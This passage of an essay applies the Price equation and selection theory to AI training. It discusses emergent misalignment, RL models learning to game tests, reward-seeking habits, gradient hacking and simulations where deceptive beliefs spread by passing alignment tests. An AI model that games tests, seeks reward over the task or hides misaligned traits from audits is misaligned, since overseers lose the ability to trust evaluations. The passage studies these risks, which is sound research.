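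The most direct use of the trait formula is to estimate $\nabla z$ and rank training examples by their products with it. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, scored its answers to 44 other questions, and used the scores to calculate the gradient of misalignment. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 random seeds for each set removed.

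| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | About 45% |
| The fifth with the most influence | About 40% |
| The fifth with the least influence | Almost 55% |

The last row suggests that the least influential examples had been reducing misalignment. But models trained only on such examples still became misaligned. Whether an example raises or lowers a trait can depend on the rest of the data and on the model's current weights. Paulo and colleagues calculated their gradients at the end of training, when the model was already misaligned.

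An example's text may give no hint of how training on it will affect a model. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched secure ones, measuring how close their gradients were to those of harmful, non-coding answers. In a Mistral model that had become misaligned, a randomly chosen insecure example was closer than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

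### A model's responses as a small population

Selection can also describe what happens inside one model during reinforcement learning. The members of the population are then the model's possible responses to a prompt, and their shares are the probabilities of giving them. Suppose a coding model has three possible responses, and training multiplies the probability of each by its reward relative to the average reward of 0.4:

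| Response | Probability | Reward | Relative reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.50 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Gaming the test | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Failure | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relative reward is the fitness $w$. If the trait $z$ is 1 for gaming and 0 for the other responses, the covariance is:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,z) = 0.25 - 0.10 = 0.15$$

This equals the 15-point rise in gaming. The rise is a selection term within the model, but it belongs to the transmission term for a population of checkpoints.

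Honest solving also rises in this round, by 25 percentage points, because its reward of 0.6 is above the average. After the round, the average reward is 0.7, which is above the reward for honest solving. If the reweighting continues, the probability of honest solving therefore falls to 0.64, 0.52 and 0.39 over the next three rounds, while gaming rises to 0.61. A developer who checked only the first round would see a large improvement in honest solving and might not worry about gaming.

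The calculation is exact for a table in which each response has its own separately adjustable probability and training multiplies each one by its relative reward. For very small steps, the change follows the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

$$\frac{dp_a}{dt} = p_a\,(r_a - \bar r)$$

Here $p_a$ is the probability of response $a$, $r_a$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the average reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives this equation for the natural gradient, a version of gradient descent that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds similar dynamics in an idealised model of GRPO when the rewards contain no errors.

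An ordinary gradient step gives a distorted version of this, even on a table. A language model gives each option a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. An ordinary step changes a response's logit by the learning rate times the response's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. For the same advantage, the logit of a more common response therefore changes more. The honest solution's logit rises by $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$ times the learning rate, while gaming's rises by only $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$ times the learning rate. Gaming therefore falls further behind honest solving at first, although the response with the highest reward still becomes the most probable eventually.

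### Why a model's entropy falls

Selection uses up variation among responses, much as it does among checkpoints. Entropy measures that variation:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$$

Entropy is high when many responses are likely and zero when one is certain. In the three-response example, it falls from 0.94 to 0.56 in the first round. Once entropy is near zero, the responses in a GRPO group tend to earn the same reward, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

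In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models on maths and coding. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Entropy dropped sharply in every model when nothing was done to preserve it. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

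They explain the fall with a covariance. Let $\pi(a|s)$ be the probability of action $a$, such as the next token, given the text so far $s$, and let $A(s,a)$ be the action's advantage. For the natural gradient:

$$H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a|s),\, A(s,a)\big)$$

For an ordinary policy gradient, $\pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)$ replaces $A(s,a)$. Entropy falls when likely actions tend to have high advantages, and rises when rare actions do better. The derivation assumes small update steps and a separate logit for every combination of text and action.

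The direct test of the covariance used only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and treated each whole response as a single action. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's likely answers are usually right.

A few tokens had an outsized effect. At the first training step, the top 0.02% had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues therefore proposed two remedies. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the gradient, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. Across seven maths benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6 with plain GRPO, 40.4 with Clip-Cov and 40.6 with KL-Cov. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8, 50.3 and 52.2 with the same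 three methods.

Later work has found limits to both the formula and the remedy. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models random rewards. Because such rewards have no covariance with the probabilities on average, the formula predicts constant entropy, but entropy changed. They attribute this mainly to clipping, which the formula leaves out. Clipping is a common safeguard that limits how far a step can change a token's probability. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training runs in which Clip-Cov slowed the collapse of entropy but did not always prevent an eventual collapse. In some runs, low entropy was a sign of useful learning.

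The natural-gradient formula can also be wrong for large steps, as the three-response example shows. Its covariance is −0.061, because the rare gaming response has the highest advantage. One round of reweighting corresponds to a learning rate of 2.5, so the formula predicts that entropy will rise by 0.15, but it falls by 0.38, mainly because the probability of failure drops to zero.

### Where shared weights break the covariance picture

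In a table, raising one response's probability affects the others only because the probabilities must add up to one. In a neural network, responses share weights, so a step on one can directly raise or lower another. If $g_i$ is the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, a small step changes that log-probability by:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_i) \approx \eta \sum_j A_j\, (g_i \cdot g_j)$$

Suppose a correct response has an advantage of 1 and an incorrect one has an advantage of −1. If the correct response's product with itself is 1 and its product with the incorrect response is 1.2, its log-probability changes by $\eta(1 - 1.2)$, or $-0.2\eta$. The correct response becomes less likely despite its high reward, because the update against the incorrect response lowers its probability more than its own update raises it. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) links this kind of interference to sudden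 jumps in entropy when training language-model agents. Responses with negative advantages strongly affected the rest of their group before a jump, and the interference weakened afterwards.

Training on some prompts also affects the model's behavior on others. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training lowered entropy on prompts outside the training domain, though more slowly than on prompts within it. A table with separate entries for each prompt would not show this effect, because training on one prompt would leave the entries for the others unchanged.

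The Price equation remains exact in all these cases because it takes fitness from the probabilities that training actually produced. Predicting fitness from reward fails, and how badly seems to depend on the training set-up. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rigorous theory of interference between tokens as an open problem, but finds that analyzing one token at a time correctly predicts the overall trend in entropy when learning rates are small.

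### Why a general habit can win

Shared weights can also favor habits that work on many tasks, because the small signals from different tasks point the same way and add up. Suppose each task's update strengthens a task-specific trick by 1 unit on that task alone, and strengthens a general habit by 0.3 units on that task and 0.03 on each of the others. With a single task, the trick grows faster. With $N$ tasks, the habit grows by $0.3 + 0.03(N-1)$ units on every task, which exceeds the trick's 1 unit once there are 25 tasks.

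The blog post *Physics of RL* builds a toy model of this effect for reward-seeking, which it defines loosely as habitually reasoning about how to achieve reward and acting on that reasoning. A model can also earn high reward without ever thinking about reward, by learning what works in each training environment. In environment $i$, the expected reward is:

$$R_i = p_i s_i + (1-p_i)\,l_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $s_i$ is the average reward of such attempts, and $l_i$ is the average reward of the others, which the post calls the local skill. The model rests on several assumptions:

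- Every attempt either is reward-seeking or isn't.
- Both skills can eventually reach the same maximum, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it.
- Progress in one environment carries over to others, and these contributions simply add up.
- Improving one skill doesn't improve the other.
- Training covers all environments at the same time.

With one environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local skill if it starts out more effective and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win without that head start if it improves fast enough. Adding environments makes whatever transfers between them improve faster. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skills barely transfer, reward-seeking can win even when it is very rare at the start, provided there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relationship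 is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with differing environments showed a similar pattern.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful, as the post acknowledges. Reward-seeking attempts would probably benefit from local skills, since knowing what a grader rewards is of little use to a model that can't write the code. According to the post, including this benefit would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. One commenter objected that the post's model has no penalty for acquiring skills. If reward-seeking depends on local skills, training might improve those skills rather than incur the penalty for an extra layer of reasoning. The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises widely. The argument therefore applies to any broadly useful habit, including harmless ones.

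A model's starting habits also affect what it learns. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the final solution can depend on which strategies the model happens to try early.

The toy model predicts that reward-seeking can take over from a lower starting frequency when training covers more tasks, but nobody has yet tested this in the way that *Physics of RL* proposes. The test would start with a language model for which reward-seeking reasoning improves performance on certain tasks, and use fine-tuning to make that reasoning common enough to study. Researchers would train the model on each task separately to measure how much that training transfers to the others, then train it on larger sets of tasks to see whether the required starting frequency falls.

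## Limits of the theory when the thing selected is a neural network

The Price equation is exact for any population, but biologists disagree about how useful that exactness is, and most of their disagreement applies to neural networks too. Networks also differ from animals in ways that the biological models leave out.

### Predicting the next round

The Price equation gives the change in an average trait over one round, but the new average alone isn't enough to work out the change over the next round. Biologists call this limitation dynamic insufficiency.

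In the earlier audits against gaming, the selection term was −7.5 points whether training was even or uneven. Suppose the developer audits again, and each extra point of gaming still costs 0.06 copies. The second selection term depends on how much the new checkpoints differ from one another:

| Training in the first round | New gaming rates | Average | Variance | Second selection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
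| Even | 20, 20, 30, 40% | 27.5% | 68.75 | −4.1 |
| Uneven | 30, 30, 30, 40% | 32.5% | 18.75 | −1.1 |

The same policy now removes far less gaming because the first round left the checkpoints more alike. Calculating how much it removes requires the individual rates as well as the average, and assumes the slope stays at −0.06.

Frank replies that dynamic sufficiency is a property of the assumptions a modeller adds to the Price equation, not of the equation itself. With the assumptions of a standard population-genetics model, the modeller can calculate as far ahead as that model allows. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* gives some sufficient assumptions. If a population contains only two types, the average determines the whole distribution. A developer whose checkpoints either have a certain exploit or lack it could therefore project the share with the exploit from round to round,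 as long as auditing and training treated each type the same way in every round. With more types, the calculation needs a further assumption, such as a normal distribution for a continuous trait.

In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, the economist Matthijs van Veelen agrees that an identity can't be dynamically sufficient or insufficient, but objects that its terms may not mean anything. One example has 27,500 simulated parents, 2,500 at each trait value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A parent with trait value $z$ has $1 + z^2$ offspring on average. This formula has no linear term, but the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.984. The Price equation with that slope reproduces the change in the average trait exactly, but the slope depends on the population's trait values. If they are symmetrical around their average, the expected slope is twice the average, so it would be 0.4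 in a population averaging 0.2.

Van Veelen's remedy is a set of Price-like equations, one for each statistical model of fitness. The version for a quadratic model is:

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \hat\beta_1 \operatorname{Var}(z) + \hat\beta_2 \operatorname{Cov}(z, z^2) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

On the same data, its two coefficients were 0.040 and 0.944, close to the true values of 0 and 1. Every equation in the set is an identity, so that is no reason to prefer the original. Choosing among them requires ordinary statistics, and therefore data. An audit that tolerates a little gaming but rejects almost any model with a lot of it would need a curve, and a developer with four checkpoints can't estimate a curve reliably.

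Gardner thinks that people who call the equation useless misunderstand how biologists use it. Frank offers a more specific defence, which separates explanation from calculation. An explanation identifies the forces acting on a trait and the direction of each, whereas calculating the outcome over time requires values for many quantities that nobody knows in nature. Frank therefore prefers comparative predictions, such as that a trait will increase if one force gets stronger. The earlier claim that training-favoured traits increase when audits become rarer is a comparative prediction, so researchers can test it without predicting the size of the increase.

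This defence suits biologists better than developers. A company preparing a release needs to know whether the rate of gaming will be 5% or 30%, not just whether it will rise or fall. But a company can record every copy and rerun training under a different selection rule, which biologists can rarely do with wild populations. It can therefore get its numbers from experiments and use the Price equation to organise them.

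### Two ways to divide selection between levels

An invented example shows a further problem with the two-level Price equation. A developer has two families of three models, each family descended from a different training run. A model either has a trait (1) or lacks it (0). The values are 1, 1, 0 in the first family and 1, 0, 0 in the second. A model with the trait leaves two copies and a model without it leaves one, whatever its family.

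Average fitness is 5/3 in the first family and 4/3 in the second. Each family's average trait and average fitness both lie 1/6 from the overall averages, in the same direction, so the covariance between families is:

$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{36}$$

The covariance within each family is 8/36. Adding the covariance between families, 1/36, gives 9/36, and dividing by the average fitness of 1.5 gives the actual rise in the trait, from 1/2 to 2/3. The Price split thus attributes a ninth of the change to selection between families, although the copying rule ignores families. The first family does better only because more of its members have the trait.

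Contextual analysis avoids this result. It uses a regression to predict each model's fitness from its own trait $z$ and its family's average $Z$:

$$w = \alpha + \beta_1 z + \beta_2 Z + \varepsilon$$

The individual contribution to selection is $\beta_1\operatorname{Var}(z)$ and the family contribution is $\beta_2\operatorname{Cov}(Z,z)$. In the example, fitness is $1 + z$, so $\beta_2$ is zero and the individual trait accounts for all of the 9/36. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, contextual analysis has become the most widely used method in experiments and field studies of multilevel selection.

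Contextual analysis can also mislead when families don't compete with each other. Suppose the developer reserves three places for each family and fills them by comparing models only with their relatives, so that a model's expected number of copies is $1 + z - Z$. A model with the trait then averages 4/3 copies in the first family and 5/3 in the second. Both families leave exactly three copies, yet the regression gives $\beta_2 = -1$, which counts as a family effect in contextual analysis.

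| Copying rule | Price: between families | Price: within families | Contextual: family | Contextual: individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies with the trait, one without | 1/36 | 8/36 | 0 | 9/36 |
| Three places for each family | 0 | 8/36 | −1/36 | 9/36 |

Biologists call the second rule soft selection. The coefficient is negative because a model with the trait does worse when its relatives also have it. This is competition within the family, so it would be odd to call it selection between families.

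Frank considers the two methods compatible, because contextual analysis starts from the covariance in the Price equation and divides it further. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, defines group selection as the between-group covariance, so the 1/36 in the first row is group selection whatever its cause. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, rejects both methods as measures of separate levels. If a group has a maximum size, its long-run success depends on how many offspring its members leave, so one cannot change selection on the group without changing selection on the members. Bourrat proposes a different split of the Price equation.

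The disagreement is largely about causes, which neither piece of algebra can identify. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the terms have a causal meaning only if someone first assumes a causal model. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, similarly conclude from a review of 94 studies that two models can be mathematically interchangeable but imply different causes of the change.

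Biologists have to infer the causal model of selection, but a developer may have written it. A model's run affects its survival if a script compares the average scores of two runs and deletes the worse run, but not if the script ranks all the models together. The causal model still has to be inferred when people choose models informally, or when thousands of users choose for reasons that nobody records.

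### Gradient descent as a kind of selection

Some writers describe gradient descent itself as a form of selection, and use evolution as evidence about what training will produce. Oly Sourbut, an AI researcher, worked out conditions under which natural selection amounts to taking noisy gradient steps:

- Fitness is a fixed, continuous function of the genome, so it doesn't depend on which other genomes are around.
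- Mutations are very small.
- The population doesn't split into species. In a simple version, each mutation either takes over or dies out before the next one arises. In a more realistic version, many mutations circulate at once and eventually mix.

A stripped-down process shows why this works. Start with weights $\theta$ and fitness $f$, and add a small random change $\delta$ that is equally likely to point in any direction and has variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight. Keep the change with probability $\tfrac12 + k\,\delta\cdot\nabla f$, so that helpful changes survive slightly more often. The average step is:

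$$\mathrm{E}\big[\delta\,(\tfrac12 + k\,\delta\cdot\nabla f)\big] = k\sigma^2\,\nabla f$$

The first part vanishes because opposite changes are equally likely. The rest points along the gradient of fitness. If fitness is the negative of the loss, this is a gradient step with learning rate $k\sigma^2$.

The equivalence holds only on average. In a large network, nearly all of each random mutation is perpendicular to the gradient, because the cosine between the two is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size for $N$ weights, or 0.00003 for a billion weights. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a gradient, finds the slope for every weight using a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once.

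Critics say the conditions are too idealised for the equivalence to matter. The noise is distributed differently from the noise in gradient descent, and step length depends differently on the gradient. One critic also expects a population spread over a network's loss landscape to split quickly into separate strands, which would look more like many training runs than one. Sourbut answers that practical optimisers such as Adam also change the length and direction of steps, and that the result places natural selection within a broad class of gradient methods without matching any one of them exactly. The answer on splitting is weaker, because the model's assumption that mutations mix rules splitting out.

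Evolution affects learned behaviour only indirectly, which is probably a bigger obstacle to drawing lessons from it. Because most animals don't inherit what their parents learned, evolution shaped something closer to the settings and built-in rewards of a learning process, while gradient descent changes the learned behaviour itself. The equivalence supports the claim that both processes climb a local slope, but it doesn't show which habits a network will learn. Calling each gradient step "selection" would also blur the distinction between training on single examples and selection among whole models, because a step changes one learner and copies nothing.

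### The comparison with selective breeding

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the comparison with natural selection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evolution favoured reproduction, yet people use contraception, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to depart from their training objectives in a similar way. Some of their critics reply that training is more like selective breeding. Breeders choose the traits they select for and the animals' living conditions, much as developers choose the reward and the training data. Dogs adapted to the conditions in which people kept and bred them, so the fair test of breeding is how dogs treat people, and most dogs treat people well.

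On this view, gradient descent should do better than breeding. It doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation, and a network trained on human writing can represent what its developers want, which a dog's genome can't do. The second advantage is less reliable, since a model can understand an instruction and not follow it.

The breeding analogy seems to fit the outer loop better than the inner one. A breeder ranks whole animals and can only work with the variation that exists, as does someone choosing among checkpoints. The power to choose the criterion is reassuring only if the criterion is good, because selection can also bring unwanted side effects. Breeders who favoured flat faces in dogs produced breeds that struggle to breathe, and developers who choose models by user ratings may likewise end up with models that flatter users.

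### Copying, chance and foresight

Breeders lose part of each gain because offspring inherit only some of what made their parents stand out. Frank's 2012 paper relates the Price equation to the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

In the breeder's equation, $R = h^2 S$, $S$ is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and that of the whole population, $R$ is the difference that appears in the next generation, and the heritability $h^2$ is the fraction of the variance that parents can pass on. A copied checkpoint has the same weights as the original, so before further training, heritability would be 1 if audits measured traits perfectly. If luck in the audit instead accounts for 40% of the variance in measured gaming rates, choosing checkpoints that measured 10 points below average would lower the true rate by only about 6 points.

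Exact copying also keeps a model's traits together. In sexual reproduction, recombination shuffles genes, so selection can eventually separate a harmful variant from the useful ones near it. A developer who keeps a checkpoint for its coding skill also keeps any tendency it has to flatter users. More training might remove the flattery, but it might also damage the coding skill, because the two traits share weights. Averaging the weights of two models mixes them, but the result may lose the good trait of one or keep the bad trait of the other.

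The selection term includes luck, as noted earlier, and luck matters more in small populations. If someone keeps one of the four checkpoints at random, that term is −15, −5, +5 or +15 points. When a developer draws $n$ copies at random, the typical size of this accidental term is:

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z)/n}$$

For the four checkpoints, that figure is 11.2 points with one copy, 5.6 with four and 1.1 with a hundred. The deliberate audit removed 7.5 points, so a single audit of this size is weak evidence that the selection rule had any effect on gaming. Bourrat treats the covariance as selection only if chance plays no part and the trait has a linear causal effect on reproduction. The evidence is weaker still when the checkpoints come from one run, because they share most of their history and may amount to far fewer independent trials than there are checkpoints.

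A trait's average can also change because the trait happens to be linked to something else the audit favours, as in the earlier example of an audit that measured only speed. Gardner deals with the equivalent problem in animals by sorting individuals into classes, such as age or sex, and measuring selection separately in each. With a handful of models, a class might have only one member, making it impossible to measure selection within that class.

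Developers, unlike natural selection, can also plan. They may keep a weak checkpoint because they expect it to improve, or change the score after finding a flaw, as the Copilot team did when it built its 19 screening cases. A slope measured in one round is then a poor guide to the next, because people have deliberately changed it. They can also bring in a model with no ancestor in the population. Frank describes an extension of the Price equation by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that covers such newcomers. If they make up a fraction $p$ of the new population and have an average trait value $\bar z^*$, then:

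$$\Delta\bar z = (1-p)\big[\operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)\big] + p\,(\bar z^* - \bar z)$$

In the audit with even training, gaming rose by 2.5 points. If a fresh run that games 5% of tests made up a quarter of the new population, the average would fall by 3.1 points instead. The equation can account for the fresh run once it exists, but it could not have predicted that the developer would add it.

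### Meiotic drive: when a part spreads at the expense of the whole

Meiotic drive is a well-studied biological case of selection inside an individual working against selection between individuals. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each of a parent's two versions of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. In meiotic drive, one version is passed on more often than the other. The t-haplotype, a group of linked genes in mice, harms developing sperm but protects the sperm that carry it. A male carrier therefore passes it to well over half of his offspring, even though it can damage the fertility of the mice that inherit it.

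The two-level Price equation describes the conflict if we treat organisms as the groups and their gene copies as the members. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a fifth of a population carries one copy of a driving gene, so the gene's frequency is 10%. Carriers have 20% fewer offspring but pass the gene to 90% of them. Selection between organisms lowers the gene's frequency by 1.7 percentage points, while drive inside the carriers raises it by 6.7. The frequency therefore rises to 15% in one generation, even though the gene reduces its carriers' reproduction.

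Fair meiosis normally prevents this by leaving genes no way to spread except by helping the organism reproduce. More generally, according to Gardner, groups will look designed for their own success only if something almost entirely removes selection within them.

Copying a neural network meets that condition because software copies every weight exactly once, so no part of the network can end up in more copies than another. Meiotic drive in the strict sense therefore can't occur when a developer copies whole checkpoints. Some researchers worry about a related possibility called gradient hacking, in which part of a network, or the whole model, influences its own training to avoid being changed. A circuit could persist, for instance, because altering it would raise the loss, but it still wouldn't gain copies at the expense of other circuits.

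Drive becomes possible when a system scores and spreads its parts separately. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, kept a collection of problem-solving rules and gave each a numerical worth. One rule earned a very high worth by listing itself as a discoverer of other valuable rules. Something similar might happen among modern agents that share notes, prompts or small add-on modules, if a note could cause agents to copy it whether or not it helped them.

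Meiotic drive is still a useful parallel for an inner loop that works against the outer one, but its remedy, fair meiosis, carries over less well. Fair meiosis equalises how often parts get copied, whereas training changes a learner's habits without copying any part of it. A developer whose reward favours gaming would have to change the reward, because fairer copying wouldn't remove that pressure.

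## Simulations: learning inside individuals and selection between them

Change inside an individual can work against selection between individuals, as meiotic drive does. It can also help selection find something that selection alone would probably miss, even when offspring inherit nothing their parents learned.

### A target that learning makes easier to find

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms with a tiny neural network of 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene is 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent) or ? (it has a switch that the organism sets by learning). Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible networks is useful, and we can assume it is the one with all 20 connections. A network with 19 of them is no more useful than a network with none, so selection alone cannot favor organisms that are closer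 to the useful network.

Each organism gets up to 1,000 learning trials. On each trial it sets all its switches at random, and it stops if it hits on the useful network. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the fitness of an organism that succeeds on trial $i$:

$$F = 1 + 19\,\frac{1000 - i}{1000}$$

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with the useful network has a fitness of 20. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents, and each offspring combines the genes of two parents. It inherits their ? genes but not the switch settings they found through learning.

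The first generation has 1,000 organisms. Each gene has a 50% chance of being ? and a 25% chance each of being 0 or 1. A single 0 makes success impossible, so only about three organisms in the first thousand have any chance at all ($0.75^{20}$ is 0.3%). Among organisms without a 0, expected fitness depends on how many genes they leave to learning:

| Number of ? genes (the rest are 1) | Expected fitness |
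|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20.0 |

With learning, fitness rises gradually as correct genes replace ? genes, rather than only when all 20 genes are correct. An organism with 12 ? genes and 8 correct ones is fitter than one with 15 ? genes and 5 correct ones, because it usually needs fewer guesses. Selection therefore spreads correct genes, and over the generations organisms are born with more of what their ancestors had to learn. This is called the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

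*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that in the original simulation, the 0 genes had disappeared by about generation 20, while roughly 45% of genes were still ?. As the bottom of the table shows, an organism with five ? genes is almost as fit as one with none, so there is little selection against the last few. When Harvey repeated the simulation 20 times for 500 generations, between 6% and 20% of genes ended as ?. In 19 of the runs, at least one gene had become ? in every organism. Descendants of the first successful organism typically made up half the gene pool within ten generations, and its ? genes spread along with its correct ones. Some of those ? genes then became fixed by chance. Similarly, once training reliably supplies a skill, selection may do little to build it into learners' starting points.

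Hinton and Nowlan's search can succeed without learning, although they reported that it never did and for years many scholars took this to mean that it couldn't. In *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015) removed the ? genes, kept the population at 1,000, and found that the correct genotype took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. Under the original mating rule, a correct genotype paired with a random one has about a 1 in 19 chance of producing a correct offspring. Its fitness of 20 gives it about 20 matings, so the expected number of correct offspring is 20/19, slightly more than one. Under the original argument, this number was below one because mating would break up the correct genotype.

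Larger populations can also find the target without learning. A population of about 10,000 does so in at least 99% of runs. A population of 100,000 takes 28 generations on average, about as long as the original simulation with learning. It tests 100,000 networks per generation, compared with up to a million for 1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials each. Learning is still more efficient if a trial takes far fewer resources than producing a new organism, which was part of Hinton and Nowlan's case for it. They also expected learning to help little where small genetic changes already improve fitness.

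Cooperation can also create a slope. Houghton replaced learning with random groups of four, which succeed if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has the correct version. The average number of correct genes per individual rose quickly from 6 to 16 and then much more slowly. When each member has 16 correct genes, the group has a 97% chance of success because members make up for one another's incorrect genes, so selection for further correct genes is weak.

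### When learning hides differences from selection

Learning can slow selection down by letting weaker individuals catch up, which biologists call the hiding effect. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2006), in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, give a simple test for which effect will occur. Let $f(x)$ be the fitness of genotype $x$ without learning, let $f_l(x)$ be its fitness with learning, and suppose that fitness rises with $x$ in both cases. The gain from learning is the ratio:

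$$g(x) = \frac{f_l(x)}{f(x)}$$

Learning strengthens selection and speeds up evolution if $g$ rises with $x$, and weakens selection if $g$ falls. Ratios matter because reproduction depends on relative fitness. Suppose two genotypes have fitnesses of 1 and 2, and learning adds 1 to each. The stronger genotype then leaves only one and a half times as many offspring as the weaker, instead of twice as many. To strengthen selection, learning would have to add more than twice as much to the stronger genotype as to the weaker, such as 4 compared with 1.

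Paenke and colleagues checked this with populations of 100 individuals whose fitness without learning was $x$. Evolution slowed when learning added $\sqrt{x}$ and sped up when it added $x^2$. Both effects were strongest when fitness depended only on the end result of learning, and weaker when fitness built up over a lifetime, especially if most of the learning came late.

The effect of learning on evolution also depends on what individuals can learn. In *How learning can change the course of evolution* (2019), simulated agents that learned which actions to take evolved the underlying aptitude faster than agents that couldn't learn. Agents that could also improve their skill evolved that aptitude more slowly, presumably because practice made up for low aptitude.

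When a developer chooses between starting points by auditing for an unintended trait, the best time to audit depends on whether training narrows or widens the differences between them. Suppose two starting points game 10% and 30% of tests before training, and both game 40% afterwards. An audit after training would find no difference, so it wouldn't help the developer choose the better starting point. If training instead raised the rates to 15% and 60%, a late audit would find a larger difference than an early one.

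### Copying models by test score

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, fitness depends on whether the network works. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026), selection instead depends on a test score that only partly tracks what people care about. Each simulated model is a list of "beliefs", Eicher's word for pieces of information that influence behaviour. A belief has a test signal, which raises or lowers the model's score on an alignment test, and a true value, which is how good or bad its effects are. The correlation between signal and value is $\rho$. Test questions activate some of a model's beliefs, and the score is an average of their signals. Models with higher scores leave more copies, whatever the true value of their beliefs.

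A belief is deceptive if it has a positive signal and a negative true value. When signal and value follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is:

$$R = \frac14 - \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{2\pi}$$

The initial deceptive share is 25% at $\rho = 0$, about 10% at $\rho = 0.8$, and zero at $\rho = 1$. In the simplest simulation, which had no mutation and 50 runs per setting, the final deceptive share at $\rho = 0$ averaged 34.7%. Signal and value are unrelated at that setting, so about half of all positive-signal beliefs are deceptive at any time. The share of positive-signal beliefs therefore rose from 50% to about 69%. Selection spread deceptive beliefs along with every other kind that scored well. At $\rho = 1$ the final share was zero because the set-up included no deceptive beliefs.

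With this distribution, the average true value of beliefs with signal $a$ is $\rho a$, so copying by signal should raise true value by a fraction $\rho$ of the rise in signal. The results fit this prediction well. The average final score was about 0.4 at every correlation, while average true value ranged from −0.03 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.40 at $\rho = 1$. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle faster. The final deceptive share stayed between 0.190 and 0.214 at every strength tested, because copying could only spread beliefs already in the population.

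Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters:

| Cluster | Average true value | Average test signal |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deceptive | −0.7 | 0.7 |

Selection on the test score can remove neutral beliefs but can't distinguish benign from deceptive ones. The final share of deceptive beliefs was 0.318 when the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, and 0.553 when it supplied 50%. The growth from 10% to 32% is probably overstated, because the final figure counts any belief with a positive signal and a negative value, and some beliefs from the neutral cluster fit that description from the start. Average true value fell to about zero when the three clusters were equally common.

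Mutation replaced some of a copy's beliefs with random ones from the whole pool, giving selection more variation to act on. Under the strongest selection, the average score rose from 0.698 without mutation to 0.962 with it. It reached 0.992 when test questions also activated similar beliefs together, which let low-signal beliefs spread alongside high-signal ones. True value didn't improve with the scores. With mutation, it went from −0.058 under the weakest selection to −0.083 under the strongest, but that drop is small compared with the variation between runs in the earlier three-cluster simulations, so it may not be a real decline.

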